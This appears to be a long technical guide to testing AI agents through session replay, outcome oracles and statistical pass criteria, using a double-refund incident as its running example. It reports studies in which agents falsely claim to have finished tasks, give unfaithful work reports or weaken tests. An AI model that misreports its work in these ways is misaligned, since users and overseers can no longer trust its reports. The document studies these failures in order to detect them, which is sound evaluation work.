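| New code at chosen boundaries | Replies at the boundaries the engineer selects | The remaining boundaries, with new code | Whether a changed tool or safeguard handles the recorded input correctly | Errors on other inputs, and changes in any part served from the record |
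| Live agent in a simulated environment | The starting state | The whole agent, with stand-ins for its services | New sequences of actions and their effect on the services' records | Differences between the stand-ins and the real services |

Full replay is quick and gives the same result every time. Common tools each record only part of the session. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes saving an agent's exchanges with the model provider to a file and replaying them at no cost. *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*, from the payments company Block, describes recording sessions with real MCP servers and playing them back. Block's engineers found that hand-written substitutes for these servers hid real behaviour, while live calls made tests unstable.

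Engineers can test a change of model or prompt by running a live model on recorded tool replies. Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose this in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* for an agent that diagnoses database outages. A new model receives the tool results from a past outage, and an engineer compares its conclusions with the old model's, step by step. The paper describes a planned trial on 50 incidents but reports no results.

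OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* uses a shorter version, in which a candidate model writes a new response at one point in a past conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of this method on GPT-5.4. Among types of unwanted behaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline of deliberately difficult prompts. The researchers call agents' tool use the hardest case, because realistic behaviour there depends on files, network services and other outside state.

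Choosing the boundaries allows more precise tests. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services use traces to write such tests. Their structural tests check the steps inside a run, such as which tool the agent called and with which inputs. To turn a customer complaint into a test, a developer takes the customer's messages from the trace and writes a check that the faulty agent fails.

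If the complaint arose late in a conversation, the developer scripts the model's earlier replies. In one of BMW's tests, the scripted replies cover a greeting and a diagnosis of the car. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test checks that it books a fitting appointment. Kohl and colleagues also reuse such tests in other languages, since the correct tool call is the same whether the driver writes in German or English. They warn that an integration test that replaces every component with a substitute shows little about how the components work together. Their evidence for the method's benefits is qualitative.

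A simulated environment lets the agent take a path that nobody recorded, but the simulated services have to behave like the real ones. *ClawsBench* (2026) built working imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services, each with its own database. It compared them with real requests and replies, fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services. *MCP-Persona* reports that tools simulated from documentation alone returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. An agent might handle one kind of error correctly and the other badly.

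### When the new version makes a different call

A recorded reply answers one request made at one moment. When a new version of the agent sends a different request, the recording may have no suitable reply. Existing systems handle this in different ways.

SymTrace compares each request with the recorded one and stops the replay if they differ. This is safe, but it stops tests of agents that have found a better way to do the task. *Firefly* (2026), a system that generates training data from recorded tool calls, tolerates some differences. It returns the stored reply if the request is identical or equivalent, has a language model adapt the reply if only a minor detail differs, and otherwise returns an error. Of the replies that reached its agents, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones.

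*GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, has a language model invent a plausible reply based on up to eight similar recorded calls. It logs these replies separately so that developers can later replace them with real ones. This may work for a hotel search, but a plausible reply about a payment could be wrong about whether the money moved.

Even identical requests can need different replies, such as requests for an account balance before and after a payment. *TVCACHE* (2026), which stores tool results during model training, therefore reuses a result only if the earlier calls that could have changed the tool's state also match. Otherwise it runs the new sequence of calls in a sandbox.

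### Chronicle in detail

Chawla and Koul's tool Chronicle implements tests with new code at chosen boundaries. A developer marks each boundary with one line of code. Each time the agent reaches a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output, and details such as the model version and settings. Recording took a median of 23 microseconds per boundary, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

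On replay, Chronicle identifies each recorded reply by the boundary's name and the reply's place in the sequence, so the second call to a tool receives the second recorded reply. The developer can also select some calls to run live with new code while Chronicle serves the others from the record, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay.

They tested it on six constructed incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and a closing model call. In one, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of shares. The agent sends the number 1,000 to a tool that treats it as a number of shares, so the tool sells about $190,000 worth. The repaired tool limits the value of an order. The test replays the recorded first model reply, including the mistaken number, then runs the tool and the closing model call live. It passes if the tool blocks the sale.

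The other incidents included a refund whose amount came from the order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, and a deleted production file. For comparison, Chawla and Koul tried a version of each test that used recorded responses at every boundary.

| Version of the tool | Correct verdict | Chronicle's chosen boundaries | Every boundary from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Fail | Fail in all 6 | Fail in all 6 |
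| Repaired | Pass | Pass in all 6 | Fail in all 6 |
| Harmless edit | Pass | Pass in all 6 | Fail in all 6 |

The version that relied entirely on the record could not detect a repair because it never ran the tool and always returned the unsafe result from the original incident.

Chawla and Koul then applied mutation testing, making 192 faulty copies, or mutants, of the repaired tools. A test kills a mutant if it can tell it apart from the correct repair. Chronicle's tests killed 51 of the mutants, while tests that returned recorded responses at every boundary killed none.

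Of the 141 surviving mutants, 110 behaved exactly like the repair on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have killed them. The other 31 changed details that the tests were deliberately designed not to check, such as a status label. Chronicle killed 51 of the 82 mutants (62%) that changed behaviour on the recorded input, and all the survivors still blocked the recorded unsafe action.

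The 110 show what a test can miss when its one recording exercises only one input. Suppose the order limit is $5,000. A mutant that raises it to $100,000 still blocks the $190,000 sale, so the test passes, but the tool would now allow a mistaken sale of $90,000. A mutant that blocks orders of exactly $5,000 also survives, because the recorded order is far above the limit. To catch both, the engineer has to add test orders just below, at and just above the limit.

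The results also come from favourable conditions. Chawla and Koul simulated every model call in the six incidents with code that always gives the same reply. The tests show that the replay mechanism works, but not how often it would reproduce a failure with a real model. The same people wrote the incidents, repairs and checks, and none of the incidents involved a retry or a loop.

### Choosing tests for the double refund

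A full replay of the refund incident would show two payment requests every time, regardless of changes to the prompt or model. The replay could check that the harness passes on the timeout message correctly, but it couldn't test a fix to the agent's decision.

Replaying recorded tool replies to a live model looks more promising, but the repaired agent may make a call that the record doesn't cover. Suppose the record holds two replies from the refund tool, a timeout and then a success, and the repaired agent responds to the timeout by querying the refund service for the payments it has made. The record has no reply to that query because the old agent never made it. If the test returns an error, the agent may hand the case to a person, and the engineer never learns whether the agent would have read the payment records correctly. If a language model supplies an invented reply, "no payments found",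 the agent may reasonably pay again, and the test fails a good repair.

A smaller change can also make the record stale. The repaired agent might add a reference number to the second request so that the service can recognise it as a repeat. The real service would then report the original payment and pay nothing more. The recorded success reply still looks suitable, but it describes another $40 payment.

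Chronicle would catch only some of these mismatches. It raises an error if a boundary served from the record receives more or fewer calls than before. A repaired agent that correctly stops after one payment request would trigger that error, and the engineer would then have to update the fixture. The check counts calls without comparing their contents, so a second request with a reference number would pass it and receive the stale reply. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce an exception recorded at a boundary that it serves from the record. If the refund tool reports timeouts as exceptions, the fixture can't recreate the timeout that started the incident.

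The main test should therefore run the live agent against the stand-in refund service described earlier, which pays the refund and then drops its reply. To respond realistically to whatever the agent does next, the stand-in needs its own records for answering later queries, and it should recognise a repeated reference number if the real service does. This test uses model calls and needs several runs, and the engineer has to compare the stand-in with the real service.

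A second, cheaper test makes sense if the repair includes a safeguard in the harness that blocks a repeated payment request until the agent has checked the first. The engineer replays the old model's recorded replies, including the second request it sent without checking, and runs the safeguard live. The test should end when the safeguard blocks that request, because the recorded closing message comes from a run in which the second payment went through. This test needs no model calls, so it can run after every code change. It checks only that the safeguard blocks unchecked retries, so it would still pass if a new model sent them constantly.

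## Checking what the agent did rather than what it reported

The live test of the refund agent needs an oracle that works whatever the agent does after the lost reply. The oracle can't rely on the agent's closing message, because the run that issued a double refund ended with the same message as a correct run.

### Reading the outcome from the system of record

A system of record is the source an organisation treats as authoritative for a particular fact. For a refund, it is the refund service's list of payments. A support ticket marked "refunded" may show only that the agent marked it. Even a tool's success reply can be wrong, and a later section covers injecting such false replies.

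*StateAct* (2026) describes a system in which a separate checker starts when an agent operating a computer tries to finish. The checker receives the original task and access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages or plans. It has to find the file or database the task names, and it rejects evidence found only in a side file the agent created.

The judge's instructions in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) apply the same principle to software work. If the agent says that eight tests pass, the judge has to rerun them. Even if they pass again, that is not enough, because the agent may have weakened the tests.

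Comparing the records before and after the run reveals side effects, such as a refund on somebody else's order. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checkers automatically, gives its customer-service checkers copies of the database from before and after the run, along with the messages. The earlier copy also helps expose faulty checks. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) runs each check of the required end state on the starting state, and revises the task or check if the check already passes. For example, if the customer had another $40 refund last month, a check that looks for any $40 refund on her account would pass before the agent had done anything.

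### The checks for the double refund

The oracle for the refund test can combine checks on the outcome, the steps and the final message:

```
payments = new payments on this order, from the refund service
requests = the agent's payment requests, from the harness's log
claim    = what the final message says about the refund

# Outcome
if there is more than one payment:                 FAIL
if there is a payment and the total is not $40:    FAIL
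if any other order's refund records changed:       FAIL

# Rule for the whole run
for each request after the first:
    if it has a new reference number
       and the agent has not successfully read the
       payment records since the previous request: FAIL

# Final message
if claim is "refunded" and the records do not
   show a payment of the stated amount:            FAIL
if claim is "not refunded" and a payment exists:   FAIL
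if claim is "handed to a person" and
   no open case exists:                            FAIL
if claim is "not sure" and the agent has already
   seen the payment in the records:                FAIL
if claim is unclear:                               NO VERDICT

# Did the run meet the fault?
if the agent saw no timeout:                       NO VERDICT
otherwise:                                         PASS
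```

The original incident fails the first check. A blind retry that happens to do no harm, because the network lost the first request, still fails the rule about repeated requests. That rule uses the harness's log because the refund service never sees a request lost on the way. (A later section covers when a retry is safe.)

The test passes if the agent reads the payment records and confirms the refund, tells the customer that it doesn't yet know whether the payment went through, or hands the case to a person. If it hands the case over, the oracle checks that a case is open, because the agent could promise that a colleague will call without asking anyone to. The matching test, in which the refund service replies normally, catches an agent that hands over every request.

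The test needs a language model only to classify the final message as one of the listed claims. Ordinary code then compares that claim with the records. Anthropic also recommends grading with code where possible and letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Here, "No verdict" serves that purpose and also covers runs in which the agent never sent a payment request and so never encountered the fault.

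### How often agents report false success

Advani measured false success on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final database with the required one. The study used 9,876 runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of the runs failed.

Advani labelled the failures by searching the closing messages for two sets of phrases. A message counted as a false success if it claimed completion, with words such as "successfully" or "all set", and admitted no failure. It counted as an honest failure if it only admitted failure or handed the case over, and as ambiguous otherwise. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels.

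| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

That is about one in ten of all airline and retail runs, and one in 270 telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only telecom worked that way, and it had just 15 false successes. Models also differed widely, with false successes making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's.

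The phrase search behind the labels doesn't compare each claim with the database. An agent that cancels the wrong booking and truthfully says so gets the same label as one that cancels nothing and says it did, even though the two faults need different repairs.

Advani's second data set doesn't require interpreting the agent's wording. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field, and separate tests check the result. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had recorded success. This figure does not describe AppWorld failures in general, because Advani excluded runs without a status and two agent designs that always recorded success on finishing. The models were also much older: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder.

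### How well judges detect it

Many teams have a language model read each trace and judge whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges on 295 tau2-bench runs.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

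The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the closing message. Supplying the full task specification did not improve on that score. Three of the judges also took the AppWorld test, where the best score was 0.54. Confident language misled the judges on tau2-bench. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the outcome.

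Simple text classifiers did better. They learn from labelled runs which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success. They scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that weren't in their training data and 0.95 on AppWorld, where the input was sequences of tool calls. When Advani let each method flag 10% of the tau2-bench runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%.

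The comparison favours the classifiers because they had labelled examples to learn from. They also transfer poorly between domains. A classifier trained on airline or retail runs and tested on the other reached at most about 0.70, although adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. Half of the runs flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. The classifiers are useful for choosing which production traces to read first, but they are too unreliable to decide whether a release passes.

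Judges have done better on evidence that shows the state of the environment. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled. A simple judge that saw the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots matched the human label in 90.9% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 86.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A phone's screen often shows whether a setting has changed, while a customer-service transcript may contain no such evidence. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because accuracy and AUROC measure different things and the phone runs included failures of every kind.

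Screenshots can also miss things. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications and checks them with code that inspects each application's internal state. The code's verdicts matched human judgments more closely than a language-model judge's did, especially on details that screenshots don't show. *AJ-Bench* (2026) instead gives judges tools for querying the environment and tells them to verify the agent's claim of completion.

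Judges are worse at finding where a run went wrong than at detecting that it did. In Wang and colleagues' *HINTBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 for telling risky traces from safe ones, but only 36 for identifying the faulty steps and the kind of fault. A rule written in code can identify the exact request that broke it.

### Unfaithful reports about real work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports that agents gave software developers in logged sessions. Of 435 reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to logging, so the share may differ inside companies.

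Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", relying on a health check that described the previous version.

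The tests and the health check were genuine, but their results were about something else. An oracle for this kind of work must therefore confirm which version a result applies to and where the change ended up.

The study also tested a much newer judge model, GPT-6 Astra, which read each report along with the record of the work that preceded it. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a structured procedure that compared each claim with the records and looked for known kinds of error, it caught 86.98%, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This suggests that strong models can check reports well when they have the right records and specific instructions. GPT-6 Astra still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with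 the detector.

They recommend scoring the report separately from the work. An evaluator can hold the work fixed and compare an overstated report, an accurate one and an overly cautious one. All three should earn the same credit for the work, but only the accurate report should earn full credit for reporting. If the score penalised only false claims, an agent could raise its score by saying less. The refund oracle includes a check on "not sure" for the same reason.

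### Grading the result or the path

An experiment in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) supports Anthropic's warning against tests that require a fixed sequence of steps. On a simulated refund desk, a rule that required the standard sequence flagged all 50 runs with a deliberately wrong tool call and none of the correct runs produced by a script. When a language model drove the agent, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks. Some of those 27 may contain real faults that the other checks can't detect, but the results on scripted runs did not show that the rule would flag so many of the language model's runs.

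Grading only the result can pass a run that reaches the correct end state while breaking rules along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success" and compares four kinds of information within each run. The examples here apply those comparisons to a refund.

| Comparison | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The policy and the agent's actions | The agent pays a refund without the required eligibility check |
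| The policy and the agent's statements | The agent says that refunds take 30 days when the policy says five |
| The agent's statements and its tool calls | The agent says that it has cancelled a subscription but never tried to |
| Tool results and the agent's statements | The tool returns $40 and the agent says $45 |

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered direct questions. They applied these tests to runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation, depending on the model and domain. When those runs no longer counted as successes, Mistral's success rate on retail tasks fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead.

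A GPT-5 judge identified the violations. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes that it found in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, but their review doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The headline range also counts every violation equally, so a misquoted policy disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised payment does.

An oracle can satisfy both concerns if it restricts only the actions that a policy or a safety requirement restricts:

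- An end-state check confirms that the customer received $40.
- A precondition requires an eligibility check at some point before the payment, whatever else happens in between.
- A prohibition rules out unchecked repeat requests, as in the pseudocode.
- A limit requires that the total paid never exceeds the amount owed. This catches an agent that pays $80 and then recovers $40, which an end-state check would miss.
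- A truth check compares the agent's statements with the records.

None of these prescribes a complete sequence. Similarly, Anthropic's illustrative refund test checks the ticket and refund records, but also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and caps the refund at $100.

Rules about the steps an agent takes should be precise enough for code to check wherever possible. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automatic verdicts agreed with human labels less often on process than on outcome, and attributes this to process being more subjective. A rule such as "the agent checked eligibility before paying" is much less open to dispute than "the agent worked carefully".

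### Errors in checkers written in code

A success checker can read the right records and still apply the wrong test. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 simulated robot tasks in three benchmarks. A language model described what each instruction required and, separately, what the checker's code accepted. It then proposed situations where the two would differ, built them in the simulator and ran the unmodified checker. A separate model judged images of the result without seeing the code.

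The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two people independently confirmed each one. Forty of the defects caused an incomplete task to pass, and 21 caused a valid one to be rejected. The five causes of these defects can easily occur in a refund oracle too.

| Cause | Defects | In the robot tasks | A similar mistake with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | Passes a bottle that the robot lifted but did not shake | Looks for a $40 payment without counting payments |
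| Indirect signal | 16 | Reads the command to open the gripper while the object is still in it | Reads the ticket's status instead of the payment |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | Rejects a stapler for an angle that the instruction never mentions | Requires particular wording in the message |
| Target too broad | 10 | Accepts positions outside those the instruction describes | Accepts any amount close to $40 |
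| Verdict too early | 3 | Passes a stack of blocks that is already toppling | Reads the records while a second payment is pending |

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored existing robot-control models, which changed up to 9.1% of a model's verdicts but left the models' rankings the same. Errors can be much larger on a single benchmark. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness.

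### Testing the oracle

A demonstration of the correct solution is a necessary test of an oracle, because it shows that the task is possible and that the oracle can pass it. It covers only one good run, though. Song and colleagues' results suggest adding incomplete runs and valid alternatives. For the refund oracle, an engineer could write these by hand:

| Known run | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
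| The agent reads the payment records after the timeout and confirms $40 | Pass |
| The agent says that the payment is unconfirmed and opens a case | Pass |
| The agent resends the request with the same reference number, and the service pays once | Pass |
| The agent retries blindly and the service pays twice | Fail |
| The agent retries blindly after a lost request, and the service pays once | Fail |
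| The agent says that it has paid $40 but never sends a request | Fail |
| The agent handles the refund correctly but falsely adds that it has cancelled a subscription | Fail |

The pseudocode above gets the last run wrong because it examines only the part of the message about the refund. The engineer needs another check that compares every claimed action with the records.

A judge might not catch this either. Mohammadi tested judges on 400 refund-desk runs, of which 100 were correct and 300 were made from correct runs but contained one deliberate fault each. A judge based on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 read every step and was told to check each one, but it still missed most of the invented promises. One run ended with a false claim that a subscription had been cancelled, and the judge declared the run correct with 92% confidence.

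Comparing results with the clean parents also reveals judges that only appear to work. When the same model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories, but it flagged the clean parents exactly as often. It could not have detected those faults because they did not change the reply. A smaller judge flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so its 99% detection rate had no practical value.

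Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean parent runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged. By this measure, the judge given only the reply scored zero on the four categories. The judge that checked each step scored a perfect 1, with no false alarms in the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The test used small models on a single simulated desk, so the method is more likely to apply elsewhere than the scores are.

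Raw agreement between two checkers can mislead in a similar way. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a rule and a judge each checked whether the evidence supported the agent's answer, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. Both marked most answers as unsupported, and at those rates they would agree about 75% of the time by chance.

Running real agents reveals mistakes in the checking code that nobody thought to write a test case for. Wei and colleagues have a capable agent attempt about 15 fairly easy tasks in each application. They save the final state of each run and compare the code's result with a language model's judgment on every requirement. When the code is wrong, they correct it and rerun it on the same saved state.

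Someone also has to read the failures before blaming the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts them into genuine failures, valid results that the checker rejected, broken tasks, and cases where the evidence is inconclusive. It then diagnoses what the agent did wrong only in the genuine failures.

Each oracle mistake should have its own regression test. Song and colleagues kept the situations behind their 61 defects for this purpose, and confirmed that the repaired checkers still accepted 1,233 expert demonstrations. In the refund suite, the false claim about the subscription becomes a permanent test of the oracle. An engineer reruns it whenever the oracle's code, judge model or judge prompt changes.

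## Judging pass or fail when results vary between runs

The oracle judges one run of the refund agent, and the next run may get a different verdict. Suppose the refund service's reply gets lost in one run out of eight, and the agent then retries blindly in 80% of those runs. The share of runs that fail, called the per-run failure rate, is 1/8 × 0.8, or 10%. An engineer who runs the unrepaired agent once has a 90% chance of seeing it pass.

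Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between a set-up's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove it. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed slightly in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

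### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For the refund agent p is 0.9, so pass@3 is 99.9% and pass^3 is 72.9%. Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect the agent to work every time. The refund agent calls for pass^k, because a customer who is owed $40 needs the agent to work reliably.

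Some release systems automatically rerun a failed test and accept it if any attempt passes, so the release check measures pass@k. Even if every run lost the refund service's reply, the unrepaired agent would pass at least one of three attempts 49% of the time.

To estimate both measures from m recorded runs with c successes, Bjarnason and colleagues count the possible groups of k runs:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
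pass@k = 1 - C(m - c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) = the number of ways to choose b items from a
```

Nine successes in ten runs give 84/120, or 70%, for pass^3.

For a suite, the team has to calculate each task's figure first and then average them. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, shows why. On one group of 32 tasks, an agent succeeded in 39.6% of individual attempts. Cubing that average would suggest that it solves about 6% of the tasks three times in a row, but it did so on 21.9%, because it solved some tasks reliably and failed others every time. Even for a single task, p^k is correct only if the runs are independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) points out.

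### How many clean runs are enough

If the true failure rate is f, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − f)^n. The engineer wants that chance to be below 5%, so that a faulty agent rarely passes. An agent that fails 10% of the time would pass 28 runs in a row with probability 5.2% and 29 in a row with probability 4.7%, so the engineer needs 29 clean runs.

Most of those runs reveal little, because the reply arrives normally in seven out of eight. If the stand-in service drops the reply every time, the unrepaired agent fails 80% of runs, so it would pass two in a row by luck only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

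Two clean runs rule out only an agent that fails about as often as the old one. An agent with a partial repair that cut blind retries from 80% to 20% would still pass both runs 64% of the time. To show at 95% confidence that the blind retry rate under the forced fault is below 5%, the engineer needs 59 clean runs, since 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%.

| What the engineer wants to rule out | Failure rate per run | Clean runs needed |
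|---|---|---|
| The old fault, in ordinary runs | 10% | 29 |
| The old fault, with the reply always lost | 80% | 2 |
| A remaining fault, with the reply always lost | 5% | 59 |
| The same remaining fault, in ordinary runs | 0.625% | 478 |

A 5% failure rate after a lost reply affects only one-eighth as many ordinary runs, which explains the last row. A run counts towards the 59 only if the agent encountered the fault and passed, so the engineer has to replace any run that has no verdict.

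A team that allows no failures will also reject some fairly good agents. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs. For a minor fault, the team could allow one failure in 93 runs. This gives the same protection against a 5% failure rate, and that agent would pass about 76% of the time.

Published advice often recommends far fewer runs, but for different purposes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found that about five runs were enough on average to tell agent configurations apart on its scientific tasks, although each configuration's own score remained quite uncertain. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent can usually detect a two-point improvement, but each run covers all 500 tasks. Nine ordinary runs of the refund test alone would miss the unrepaired agent 39% of the time.

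### False alarms across a suite

Even a small failure rate in each test can make the whole suite fail often. If 200 independent tests each pass 99% of the time, the probability that they all pass is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The other 87% of suite runs contain at least one failure even though nothing has changed. For the whole suite to pass 95% of the time, each test would have to pass about 99.97% of the time.

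A team can instead check whether the agent's pass rate on each test has dropped since the last version, but this also produces false alarms. Teams usually judge a drop by its p-value, the probability of seeing a drop at least this large if the agent hadn't got worse. If the team raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, about ten of the 200 tests will raise false alarms even if the agent hasn't changed.

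*AgentAssay*, which presents a statistical framework for testing agents, uses the Holm correction for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be no more than 0.05/200, the next no more than 0.05/199, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole suite to 5%, but at the strictest limit, a test needs roughly 2.6 times as many runs to detect the same drop.

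Rerunning only the failed tests, many times each on both the old and new versions, often saves compute. The count from these reruns should exclude the original failures. Those tests were selected because they failed, so including the failures would make the new version look worse than it is.

Repeating a few tests many times doesn't make up for having few tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 overall and by 0.300 on a single task. If the tasks counted equally, that task accounted for the entire lead. The comparison was rerun three times per configuration, but the repeats were averaged within each task, leaving five paired observations rather than fifteen.

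### Thresholds and inconclusive verdicts

Some tests can allow a certain share of runs to fail. For example, a support agent may need to route at least 85% of tickets correctly, but an observed 90% doesn't always show that it meets that threshold. *AgentAssay* therefore calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates reasonably compatible with the results. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive.

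With 45 successes in 50 runs, the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 90 in 100, the lower end is still only 83%. With 180 in 200, it is just above 85%, so the test passes.

*AgentAssay* suggests capping routine release checks at 30 runs per test. Under the interval rule, a test with a 90% threshold could never pass within that cap, because the lower limit is 88.6% even when all 30 runs succeed.

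For comparisons between versions, the framework declares a regression if the p-value is below 0.05 and the observed drop is at least a size chosen in advance. If it finds no significant drop, the test passes only if there were enough runs to detect one. The formula for the number of runs of each version is:

```
n = 8.56 × [p_old(1 - p_old) + p_new(1 - p_new)] / drop²
```

The 8.56 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. Detecting the drop in ticket routing described earlier, from 93% to 71%, would take 48 runs of each version, while detecting a drop from 93% to 90% would take nearly 1,500.

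The rule can miss more regressions than its stated 90% detection rate implies. If the true drop equals the chosen minimum, the observed drop will fall below that minimum about half the time, and the rule will not declare a regression. A team that wants to catch ten-point drops reliably should set the minimum well below ten points.

*AgentAssay* uses the verdicts to decide whether to release an agent. A pass allows deployment if the tests also cover enough of the agent's behaviour, a failure blocks deployment, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. If the test guards payments, that person should normally order more runs before allowing the release.

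### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Repeating a test until it passes makes a faulty agent more likely to be accepted. Suppose a team requires 29 clean ordinary runs and starts a new series whenever a run fails. The unrepaired refund agent has a 4.7% chance of passing any one series, but a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models with fewer samples, describes the same problem with ordinary confidence intervals. They can lose their guarantee if the tester keeps updating them and uses them to decide when to stop.

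Sequential tests avoid this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. *AgentAssay* uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one, with a 5% chance of rejecting the better agent and a 10% chance of accepting the worse one. A running score starts at zero. Each success lowers it by 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8, and each failure raises it by 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1. The agent passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches +2.89.

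Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. One failure cancels out about six successes. By *AgentAssay*'s formulas, the test takes an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. (The paper's worked example gives 34 for the second case, which does not match its formula.)

Newer methods let the tester check the results at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through a bettor who wagers against the claim that nothing is wrong. If the claim is true, the game is fair and the bettor is unlikely to win much, so large winnings are evidence against the claim. In a fair game, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that, for two fixed success rates, this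 approach matches Wald's test with the boundary for accepting the agent removed.

The refund test can use a simpler rule, which is to fail the agent at the first double payment and pass it only after 59 clean runs. Testing an unrepaired agent then takes 1.25 runs on average, and only an agent with no double payment in its first 58 runs needs all 59. Stopping early to reject an agent doesn't make a bad agent more likely to pass.

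### What *AgentAssay*'s experiments show

The paper reports 7,605 runs with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shopping, customer-support and coding scenarios. The runs cost $227 in total. The main comparison covered ten pairings of model and scenario, with 25 repetitions of each method.

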